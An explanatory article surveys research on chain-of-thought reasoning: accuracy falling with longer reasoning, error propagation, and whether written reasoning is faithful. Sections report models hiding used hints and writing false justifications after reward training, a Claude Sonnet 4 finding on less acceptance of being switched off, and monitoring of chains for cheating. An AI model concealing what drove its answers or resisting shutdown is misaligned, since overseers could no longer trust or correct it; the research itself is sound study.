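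Claude Opus 4 answered almost every fruit question correctly with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% with long reasoning, whether the reasoning length was requested or left to the model. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% to 30%, but only when it chose its own reasoning length. OpenAI's o3 held steady at the requested lengths, perhaps partly because its reasoning chains were shorter. When the distractors were snippets of computer code, Opus 4 dropped to about 80% and o3 improved with more reasoning.

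The written steps suggest that models tend to use everything in the prompt. This usually helps, since most math problems contain few irrelevant numbers, but longer reasoning gives the model more chances to use irrelevant details.

A familiar-looking question can have the same effect. Gema and colleagues worded trivial questions to resemble famous puzzles. For example, they stated that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there are. Models started on the complicated solution to the birthday paradox. But o3 did better when the prompt contained more distractors, probably because they hid the resemblance to the puzzle.

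In another task, which used real data, the model had to predict a student's grade from features such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours had by far the strongest correlation with actual grades, at 0.73. Without reasoning, Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which seem relevant but were less predictive, and its errors grew. When the prompt included 16 students with their grades, the model had examples to check its assumptions against, and it kept relying mostly on study hours however long it reasoned.

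These tasks were built to expose failures, so they can't show how common such failures are. Accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on GSM8K and three similar sets of arithmetic problems, including one that contains irrelevant sentences. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the comparison of shorter and longer responses on more realistic tasks. Longer responses were more accurate on multi-hop questions and simulated customer service for a shop when there were no distractors, but less accurate on every benchmark and for every model when there were. The models chose their own response lengths, so confusion may again explain some of the pattern.

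Longer reasoning can also change answers to questions that have no correct answer. When asked how it would feel about developers switching it off in favor of a better assistant, Claude Sonnet 4 gave accepting answers 60% of the time with short reasoning and 47% with long reasoning. o3's share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Most models and most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend, but Sonnet 4's result is a good reason to run safety tests at several reasoning lengths.

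### Carrying on after the right answer

Researchers use "overthinking" to mean several things, including unnecessary reasoning that doesn't reduce accuracy. It lowers accuracy when a model reaches the right answer, keeps reasoning, and switches to a wrong one.

A small calculation shows why rechecking can cut both ways. Suppose that each time a model reconsiders, it has a 5% chance of abandoning a right answer and a 20% chance of replacing a wrong one with the right one. If $A_n$ is its accuracy after $n$ rounds of this, then

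$$A_{n+1} = 0.95\,A_n + 0.20\,(1 - A_n)$$

Accuracy moves towards 80% wherever it starts. Reconsidering therefore helps on hard problems where the model's first answer is right half the time, but lowers accuracy on easy ones where the first answer is right 90% of the time. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes how accuracy in real models often rises with the length of the chain and then falls, which these fixed percentages could not produce. The chance of replacing a right answer with a wrong one presumably grows as the chain gets longer.

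The chains from the fruit questions follow this sequence almost exactly. The model gets distracted, considers the simple answer, and then returns to the distractors. Gema and colleagues also compared short and long responses to zebra puzzles, which ask for the one arrangement of people and their properties that fits a list of clues. The short responses worked through the clues systematically, while the long ones tried every possible arrangement and kept doubting earlier deductions. Even the largest puzzles needed only about 6,400 of the 16,000 tokens allowed, so running out of space doesn't explain the failures. But accuracy fell consistently with length only when the models chose their own lengths. When Opus 4 was asked for specific lengths, its accuracy rose, fell, and rose again as the requested length increased.

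Experiments that limit reasoning length give better evidence that length itself can do harm. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on stories that require working out what a character knows or believes. Longer reasoning was again associated with failure, and capping thinking tokens reduced the problem. Moderate reasoning gave the best results. The survey describes a more extreme case, in which models that were given the correct answer discarded it and resumed reasoning.

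Overthinking is hard to fix just by reducing self-doubt. The method in *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt* (2025) lowered the rate of self-doubt from 62% to 38% on the competition problems in MATH-500, but raised it from 6% to 17% on GSM8K. Some models also have the opposite fault and drop promising lines of thought too early, even in long chains. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Yue Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that wrong responses to hard problems used about three times as many tokens as right ones and switched approaches about five times as often.

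Researchers have not agreed on why accuracy falls in long chains. Wu and colleagues attribute it to errors that accumulate faster when each small step is harder. *The Deterministic Horizon* instead argues that the limited capacity of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens, lowers accuracy as the text grows.

### Chains that read well on unfamiliar problems

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that written reasoning works only on problems similar to those a model was trained on. They quote a response from Google's Gemini, which was asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year. Gemini correctly explained that 1776 is divisible by 4 and so was a leap year, but then concluded that the country was founded in a normal year.

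The researchers trained small models from scratch on four-letter strings to control exactly what the models had seen. The models learned two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the last letter to the front, so ABCD becomes DABC. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer.

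The models were always right on combinations they had seen in training. In one test, they had trained on every pair of operations except moving the last letter twice. On that pair, they wrote the correct intermediate string every time but gave the correct answer 0.01% of the time. A model would correctly write DABC and then apparently finish as if the problem were one of the pairs it had trained on.

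By contrast, models trained on the two operations in one order and tested on the reverse order always reached the right answer through a wrong step. Both orders turn ABCD into QNOP, for example, so a model could apply the operations in the order it had learned and still be correct.

Small changes in length were just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings got nothing right on strings of three or five letters, and models trained on two operations failed on one or three.

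Zhao and colleagues support their view with a bound on the error:

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \Lambda\,\Delta + \text{a sampling term}$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how far the test problems are from the training problems, and $\Lambda$ depends on the model and the task. The bound is an upper limit on the error. A model that handles unfamiliar problems perfectly would also satisfy it, so the bound doesn't show that the error must grow with distance. Evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

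These findings may not apply to large models. The standard version had four layers, represented each token with 32 numbers, and was trained only on two operations on short strings. Training only on four-letter strings gives a model no evidence that length can vary. The researchers maintain that their principles extend to large pretrained models, and they found the same behavior at several model sizes, but they trained all of those models on the same narrow material. They did not test the effect of broader training data, which might matter more than size.

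In a follow-up experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that further training on about 0.015% of the new data, or roughly 70 strings if that is a share of the full set, was enough for a model to start handling an unseen combination. They call this a patch, but it could equally mean that the model already had the parts and needed very little training to combine them.

Evidence from large models makes it hard to defend the strong claim that written steps only reproduce patterns from training text. The preview of o1 that McCoy's group tested did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, and the solutions to the open problems that OpenAI released in October 2026 could not have been in any training text, although individual steps in those proofs may resemble steps the models had seen. A chain can still read smoothly and contain correct steps, yet end in an answer that doesn't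 follow from them.

### Wide problems and deep problems

In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) asked what kind of problem benefits from written reasoning when everything else is equal. They generated more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, which combines simple claims with words such as "and", "or" and "implies". They wrote each statement and its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They trained some models to write out the proof before saying whether a statement was true or false, and others to answer at once.

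The researchers measured the depth and breadth of each family of statements. Depth is the number of steps needed to settle a statement, including dead ends. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size. Two of the four families were broad and mostly shallow, and the other two were narrow. The deepest family was based on the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons share a hole. Formal proofs of such statements can grow exponentially with the size of the statement.

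The models were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested on statements with longer proofs. On the broad families of statements, models that wrote proofs usually did better than those that answered directly, especially the larger models. On the narrow families, direct answering did better, by as much as 50 percentage points on the pigeonhole statements for a model with 7 billion parameters. The pattern was the same in three families of open models.

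A model that answers directly doesn't have to follow the formal proof, so it may succeed even though the theorems about depth imply that direct answering should fail on long chains of dependent steps. In the simplest pigeonhole problem, it only has to compare the number of pigeons with the number of holes, however long the proof is. The study used a harder version in which each pigeon fits only some holes, but that version may have a shortcut too. A shortcut is also more likely to keep working in a narrow family of problems that all look alike.

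The models that wrote proofs made fewer ordinary mistakes overall than the direct models. When they lost, it was mostly because they failed to finish a proof on a deep problem and so gave no answer. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a blog post by two of the researchers, suggests instead that long chains dilute the information needed for the answer. That explanation comes from their theory of a much simpler task, which the paper keeps separate from its results on the proof-writing models.

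In the simpler task, symbols form $B$ separate lines of $D$ symbols each, and a one-layer transformer has to say whether one symbol leads to another. More lines make the task broader, and longer lines make it deeper. A model that writes first lists all the symbols in the relevant line. If $H$ is the width of the network, the deepest task it can learn grows as

$$D_{\text{direct}} \propto H, \qquad D_{\text{steps}} \propto \sqrt{H}$$

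Making the network four times as wide lets a direct model handle lines four times as long, but it lets a model that writes steps handle lines only twice as long, because the one symbol that matters gets harder to pick out of a longer list. Greater breadth hurts the direct model instead. As breadth $B$ increases, the direct model's accuracy on distances longer than it trained on falls roughly as $1/B^2$, while the accuracy of the model that writes steps stays level.

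These results may not carry over to current reasoning models. Tong and colleagues trained their models to imitate fixed proofs, whereas reinforcement learning can teach a model to choose shorter routes and to stop. Their proofs were also formal, not in ordinary language. Even so, strong recent models still have trouble with deep logic problems. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), GPT-5.5 was the best model overall, but it sometimes rejected provable statements on problems 22 steps deep. Summaries of its reasoning showed it starting correctly and then making errors, such as declaring a necessary fact missing when the prompt contained it.

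### More effort, opposite results

In *CaveBench*, a test published in November 2026, Lin, Yang and colleagues found that a higher effort setting can have opposite effects on two models answering the same questions. Each question shows seven images from inside a simulated apparatus, such as a vehicle cabin with hanging balloons and pendulums. Someone outside operates the controls between images, and the model must work out which controls were used at each of the six steps. An answer is marked correct only if all six steps are right.

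| Effort | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 59.5% | 15.5% |
| High | 74.0% | 8.0% |

On 200 questions, Gemini's score fell from 31 correct answers at low effort to 16 at high effort, a larger drop than chance would usually produce. The initial limit on output tokens could explain part of the drop. It was the same at every effort level, so longer reasoning was more likely to hit it, although the researchers made a further call to complete some answers.

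Even Sol didn't improve on every apparatus. On one with driven pendulums, its accuracy rose from 40% at low effort to 100% at high effort. On another, where the model reads the load on a transparent material from colored patterns, its accuracy fell from 70% to 50%. Each apparatus had only ten questions, so the drop was a difference of two questions.

Lin and colleagues suggest that greater effort can lead a model to attend to more details in the images without interpreting them correctly, and that the misread details then enter its later reasoning. They didn't test this directly, but it fits an error analysis in *PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems that change step by step. As effort rose, models made fewer mistakes searching for a solution and drawing conclusions, but about as many working out what a single move does. If reading an image is like working out a move, extra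 effort would leave the misreadings in place and add more reasoning based on them.

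## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

Written reasoning only partly shows how a model reached its answer. The steps give a reader something to check, but a model can leave out a fact that decided its answer, or write steps that its answer doesn't depend on. How often this seems to happen varies widely between tests. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint planted in its prompt, the hint appeared in its reasoning only a quarter of the time. The same model showed signs of a hidden bias on just two of 4,834 pairs of ordinary factual questions. Omissions also seem much rarer when a model can't do the task without writing out the steps.

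### What a reader gains

GPT-4's wrong answer of 457.6 to 328 × 7/5 + 31 did not show where the mistake was. If the model had first written "328 × 7/5 = 426.6", a reader with a calculator could have found the error, corrected it to 459.2, and finished the sum. Checking one line is usually easier than solving the whole problem. This check works even if the model got its answer some other way, because the reader is judging the written argument.

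*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that build chain of thought into a model or dataset also treat it as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did. This use assumes that the chain describes what happened inside the network, which is a separate question from whether its steps are correct.

### Valid, faithful and load-bearing

A reader can ask three things about a chain:

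- Are the steps valid? Each one has to be true and follow from what came before.
- Is the chain faithful? It has to reflect the computation that produced the answer.
- Is it load-bearing? Changing a step has to change the answer.

A chain can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the prompt for the pens problem (23 boxes of 12, 100 pens sold, the rest in bags of 8) might sometimes contain a note with an answer.

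| What the model does | Valid | Faithful | Load-bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates 276, 176 and 22 in writing, using each result for the next | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slips and writes 23 × 12 = 286, then continues correctly to 23 bags | No | Yes | Yes |
| Takes 22 from the note, then writes out the correct calculation | Yes | No | No |
| Sees a wrong note with 20, and writes 23 × 12 = 260 so that the sum comes out at 20 | No | No | Yes |
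| Works out 22 silently by the same three steps, then writes them down | Yes | Yes | No |

In the third row, the chain gives a correct solution but doesn't mention the note. In the fourth, the false product does lead to the answer, but the chain doesn't explain why the model wrote a false product. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of adding 36 and 59 by the method taught in school was valid but unfaithful, like the chain in the third row, though Haiku gave it after answering.

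A reader can judge validity from the text alone. For the other two questions, researchers have to run experiments.

### Cutting and corrupting chains

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) mostly tested whether a model's answers depended on its chains of thought. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and sampled 100 chains for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. They cut each chain after every sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. If the first sentence alone led to the same answer as the full chain, the rest had made no difference to the answer.

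In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, and the task was to find what share of the whole population owns at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. When the altered sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67%.

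The table shows roughly how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over the places where the cut or the mistake came.

| Questions | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
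| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

On the algebra questions, the model did poorly without its chain, and its answers depended heavily on the chain. On the easy science questions, it nearly always gave the same answer it would have given without one. But a chain can change the answers without making them more accurate. On LogiQA, the steps often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only about one point, and on HellaSwag they lowered accuracy.

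Larger models relied on their chains less. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing steps more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, the chain mattered less when the model was bigger or the sum was easier, probably because a more capable model can already get the answer without it. Whether a chain affects the answer therefore depends on how hard the task is for that particular model, and when a strong model writes a chain for an easy question, the chain may have little effect on the answer.

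An unchanged answer is ambiguous, though, because the model may have ignored the mistake or noticed and corrected it. The researchers judged at least 80% of the inserted mistakes plausible, but some weren't mistakes at all. Lanham and colleagues also acknowledge that none of this measures faithfulness directly, because they had no separate view of the model's internal reasoning. Models could in principle hide useful information in their choice of words, but the researchers ruled this out by having another model paraphrase the chains, which left accuracy about the same.

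### Hints that go unmentioned

To test faithfulness from the outside, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer, so they usually add an influence themselves. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put a biasing feature into some prompts, such as solved examples that favored a certain answer, and compared the results with those from similar prompts without it. If every solved example has (A) as its answer, and the model switches from (C) to (A), the pattern explains the switch, whatever reasons appear in the chain. As Lanham and colleagues describe the results, the answers followed the bias, but the chains contained other explanations.

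In April 2025, Anthropic reported a similar test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor favored a certain option. Another was an answer placed in made-up metadata. A third was a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to a system, along with the answer and the choice of whether to use it. Some hints pointed to the right option and some to a wrong one. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time and R1 did so 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included the unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

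The chains that omitted the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Anthropic then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard math and coding problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its chain would report its reasoning more honestly. The model did mention hints more often at first, but the rate leveled off at 28% on MMLU questions and 20% on GPQA.

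A final experiment rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. It learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings, under 2% of its chains disclosed this. It often wrote a false justification instead. In Anthropic's illustration, a model is asked what increases cancer risk and given a hint pointing to fish. It then writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

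Newer models score higher on tests of this kind, but the figures are hard to compare. *Lie to Me* (2026) covers 12 reasoning models, whose chains acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases where it had influenced the answer. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 got 74.8%, almost twice its score in Anthropic's test, so much of the apparent progress presumably comes from different questions, hints and grading methods. Even on the same chains, a second grading method raised GPT-OSS-120B from 84.9% to 94.7% and lowered OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from 81.0% to 71.9%.

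### Asking the question both ways

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful chains on ordinary questions, with no answer suggested in the prompt. They asked each question in both directions. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it answered No 198 times out of 200, reasoning correctly about hemispheres. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the right answer was Yes, but the model answered No 126 times out of 200. In one of these chains it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each chain looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards No and produced an argument to fit.

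The study used 4,834 such pairs, with ten answers to each question. It counted a pair as unfaithful only if three things held:

- accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- the model leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5% across similar questions;
- the version it did worse on had the answer that went against this leaning.

GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku with 7.42%. Reasoning models had much lower rates, with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 0.04% with thinking turned on and 1.84% without it.

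Sonnet's figure is low partly because the model sometimes declined to answer. With a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens, it answered "unknown" at least once in ten tries on 27% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and the rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly because the model sometimes made up reasons for answering Yes or No.

Ambiguous questions also inflated the early results. The first versions of the study gave rates from 3.2% to 19.6%, and stricter filtering lowered them to the present figures. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the data is still ambiguous, so the smallest rates are hard to interpret. They collected more answers for the eight models with the lowest rates, and 76% of the flagged pairs still met the criteria.

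Some of these cases may not be rationalization, because rewording a question might only change which facts the model recalls. In the typical model, about half the flagged pairs involved different facts and no change of argument, which is consistent with this explanation. In about 18%, the model cited the same facts but argued differently, which is harder to explain by recall. The researchers could also partly read the model's leaning from its internal state before the reasoning began. This is decent evidence for rationalization, but it doesn't yet explain how rationalization happens.

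The test detects only reasons that make a model contradict itself, so a rate of 0.04% doesn't mean that the other 99.96% of chains are faithful. A model that always gave the answer a Stanford professor suggested, and left this out of its reasoning, could pass. This is why Claude 3.7 Sonnet can score nearly perfectly on this test and poorly on Anthropic's.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports many more unfaithful chains without planted hints. In one example, the model attributed a choice to the fame of the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* in its chain. The paper also describes chains that contain no false reason but omit so much of the decision that a reader couldn't predict what the model would do.

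### When an unfaithful chain is good enough

A chain of thought can misrepresent how the model found its answer and still be a correct argument that anyone can check, just as a mathematician's proof can be valid even if the mathematician guessed the result first. For many uses, such an argument is all a reader needs.

The written argument may look complete when it isn't. Arcuschin and colleagues also studied 215 problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for US and Canadian undergraduates. One asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, tried a single set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that it had examined the problem carefully, and concluded that only n = 1 works. The answer is right, but the chain of thought doesn't prove it. When the researchers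 showed the step to the same model in a separate conversation, it classified the deduction as invalid. For all three developers tested, models with built-in reasoning took such shortcuts less often than models without it.

A reader who knows some mathematics can catch this without knowing anything about the network, but questions of judgment are harder to check. If a model recommends one job candidate over another, every statement in its chain may be true, yet something the model never mentions may have influenced which facts it included. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains are more useful for discounting bad answers than for confirming good ones. That seems right for most subjects, except when a reader or a program can verify the argument in full.

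The blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2024, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, that other ways of explaining a model have similar problems with faithfulness and express less than written reasoning does. The feature graphs of Haiku have such a problem because they depict an imitation of the model. In *Would this change your answer?*, tools for looking inside a small reasoning model gave no advantage over reading the transcript.

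### When the work doesn't fit in one pass

All of Anthropic's hints were easy to use. A model can read "the answer is A" and act on it in one forward pass, so it doesn't need to write anything about it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests what happens when the hint is hard to use.

The researchers gave three models math problems that the models couldn't solve, each with one of 131 clues. The problems had whole-number answers instead of multiple-choice options, which made guessing impractical. Some clues stated the answer outright. Others hid it, for example in an email that gave the target as the solution to a brainteaser plus 4. The researchers estimated how likely each model was to decode each clue without writing out its reasoning. If the chance was 1% or less, they classed the clue as requiring a chain of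 thought.

Across 21,272 runs with clues of this kind, there were only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its working on the clue nor mentioned it, and those three may have been labeling errors.

This result rests on a looser standard of faithfulness than Anthropic's. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the chain describes a dream about multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. Under Anthropic's standard, the chain is unfaithful because it gives a false source for the calculation. METR counts it as faithful by its looser standard because the chain shows every major step. By the stricter standard, the models were unreliable even on complex clues.

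The relaxed sense may be enough for catching misbehavior. METR had OpenAI's o3 read the problems and chains, without the clues, and judge whether the model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of the runs that didn't. It caught about 99% even when the models could read the clue at a glance. The problems were far too hard for the models, so o3 could probably spot many of these runs because they had a correct answer without a real solution. METR also used an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more.

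The result fits the explanation based on depth, because computation too long for one pass must leave some trace in the text. It is less reassuring about influences that fit easily into one pass, such as a prejudice or a tendency to please the user.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a broader set of 13 tests. In each, a second model tried to predict something about the first model's behavior, such as whether it had cheated or used a hint. The second model predicted much better when it read the chain than when it read only the actions and final answer, and longer chains improved its predictions. The main exception was a test of reasoning about flattering the user, where it could learn very little from the chains.

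Effort settings therefore affect transparency as well as accuracy. OpenAI found that a smaller model at higher effort could often match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, though it used more computation. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, also helped with monitoring. The useful information was mostly in the new chain of thought rather than the reply to the user.

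### What users actually see

These experiments used the raw chain of thought, which people who use the leading commercial models don't get. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, developers can request a summary, but the company doesn't release the reasoning tokens. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted record of the reasoning with an optional summary.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the most detailed account, a different model writes the summary of the reasoning, and no setting returns the original. Anthropic says it shows summaries to prevent misuse. By default, its newest models return no reasoning text, though customers pay for every hidden token. Some of these models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer when asked.

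A summary may misrepresent a chain of thought that itself may not reflect what the network did. If the summary skips the line containing a mistake, the reader can't find the mistake and loses the main benefit of written steps. Anthropic describes its summaries as preserving the key ideas, but users have no original to compare them with. Anyone can still read the full text from models with openly available weights, such as DeepSeek-R1.

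### Do visible steps make people trust wrong answers?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on high-school graduates. Each participant saw eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Most of the problems were too hard for the participants to solve, and half the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers.

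| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full chain accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as that of the group who saw both sides. These figures don't really support the paper's conclusion that chains persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. The results for the argument written afterwards come closer to that pattern, but with about 100 wrong answers per group, a difference of four points could easily be chance.

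Worryingly, participants judged answers less accurately when they found the chain helpful. In those cases, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't find the chain helpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Participants rated full chains worst at showing how the AI had reached its answer, and rated explanations written afterwards best, even though a different model had written them.

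In a larger study, *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice flaws in the reasoning itself. They showed 800 people one chain each, in which a model judged whether the behavior in an image and a short text was morally acceptable. They had left some chains intact and damaged others in one of three ways. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error.

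| Chain | Readers who reported an error | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Important step left out | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail added | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Most readers missed the omissions, which were also the most common flaw in chains that models had written without interference. Since 15.5% reported an error in an intact chain, the share who really spotted an omission was probably lower than 39.4%. These omissions left a gap in the argument that readers could find, but there is no such gap when a model leaves out a hint and writes a complete argument without it.

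Trust was strongly correlated with agreement, and people who shared the model's verdict also reported fewer errors. Compared with neutral wording, confident wording such as "definitely" and "without doubt" lowered the odds of a reader reporting an error by about 39%, but hardly changed how much readers agreed with the model or trusted it.

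## Why can one early mistake spoil a whole chain?

One early mistake can spoil a whole chain because later steps use its result, and the model can't erase what it has written. Even if every later step is valid, the answer may still be wrong. A mistake in the text can also make a model more likely to make another, although reasoning models seem to avoid this in some settings. A well-known argument that long chains are bound to fail depends on the assumption that a model never recovers from a mistake. Without that assumption, the argument's prediction changes completely.

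### One wrong digit

In the pens problem, a shop has 23 boxes of 12 pens, sells 100 and packs the rest in bags of 8. Suppose the model gets one digit of the first result wrong:

> 23 × 12 = 266 pens.
> 266 − 100 = 166 pens left.
> 166 ÷ 8 = 20.75, so 20 full bags.
> The answer is 20.

The right answer is 22, but the subtraction, the division and the decision to leave out the part-filled bag are all correct. A reader who checked only the last three lines would find nothing wrong.

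The 266 is now part of the network's input, like the 23 and the 12 in the question, and nothing marks it as doubtful. The network could multiply 23 by 12 again, but in a worked solution the line after a product usually uses it. If the model later writes "wait, 23 × 12 is 276", it also has to redo the subtraction and the division, because both results depend on 266.

*Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) compares right and wrong chains for the same prompts by measuring how strongly each step depends on the text before it. In the right chains, the network's early layers kept drawing on the question and on several earlier steps. In the wrong ones, they drew mostly on the current step and its neighbors. A model in that state would have trouble noticing that 266 doesn't fit the question. But the comparison can't show whether the model started drawing less on the question before it went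 wrong or after.

Training may add to the problem. In ordinary training, a model predicts the next token of other people's text, but in use it continues its own text, mistakes included. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) proposes a way to measure its effect. If mistakes had no influence on later text, the total error would grow in proportion to the text's length, but the paper reports that it grows faster. Reinforcement learning should reduce the mismatch, because it trains a model on its own chains.

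False facts spread through a chain in the same way as arithmetic slips. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chain that calculates how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The chain puts the launch in 1992 instead of 1990, then subtracts 1992 from 2025. The subtraction follows from the stated date, so a check of the logic alone would miss the error.

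### What depends on what

Chen and colleagues built a tool that traces such errors by finding the earlier steps that each step relies on. It produces a dependency graph, with a point for each step and an arrow from that point to every later step that uses it. The graph for the pens problem is a line of three points. It becomes more interesting if the shop charges $1 for each loose pen and $6 for a bag, and the question asks for the shop's total income.

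| Step | Correct chain | After the slip | Later steps that depend on this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pens in stock | 23 × 12 = 276 | 266 | 2, 3, 4 and 6 |
| 2. Pens left | 276 − 100 = 176 | 166 | 3, 4 and 6 |
| 3. Full bags | 176 ÷ 8 = 22 | 20 | 4 and 6 |
| 4. Income from bags | 22 × $6 = $132 | $120 | 6 |
| 5. Income from loose pens | 100 × $1 = $100 | $100 | 6 |
| 6. Total income | $132 + $100 = $232 | $220 | none |

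If every step uses the one before it, an error at step $k$ of $n$ can reach all $n-k$ steps that follow. In a chain of five steps, an error in step 1 can reach four later steps, while an error in step 4 can reach only one. Early errors usually do more damage, but only because more steps tend to depend on the early ones. If the model wrote step 5 first, a mistake there would still affect only the total.

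A later step can also remove an error. The model rounds down to full bags, so any product from 276 to 283 gives 22 bags, and the mistake 23 × 12 = 277 would not have changed that number. Other calculations magnify errors. If each step triples the previous result, an error of 1 becomes an error of 59,049 after ten steps.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the effect of an error's position on Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. They took chains that had led to right answers, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. An error a quarter of the way through led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 27.4% for an error halfway through and 22.5% for one three quarters of the way through. More steps depend on an early error, but the model also has more chances to notice it, which may be why the difference isn't larger. The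 difficulty of the task mattered more than the position of the error.

Errors that models make on their own can follow the same course. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) tested whether DeepSeek-R1 could find a path through large networks of numbered points. The paper examined 20 attempts in which R1 reported that there was no path. In 15 of them, R1 had left out a necessary link that it had stated earlier. It then searched the remaining branches correctly, and without that link, "no path" was a reasonable conclusion.

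### Inherited errors and new ones

The step "266 − 100 = 166" is correct arithmetic, but it is hard to label as right or wrong if the 266 came from an earlier mistake. In one chain from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), the model dropped a pair of parentheses from a true-or-false expression in its second step, then correctly evaluated the altered expression. The paper avoids having to label such later steps by discarding everything after the first error in each chain.

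Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, kept the later steps and sorted them. They compared the model's dependency graph with the correct one and put each result into one of four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | This result and everything it depends on are right | 276 − 100 = 176 |
| Local error | A wrong calculation from right inputs | 23 × 12 = 266 |
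| Propagation error | A right calculation from wrong inputs | 266 − 100 = 166 |
| Restoration error | A wrong calculation that happens to give the right value | 266 − 100 = 176 |

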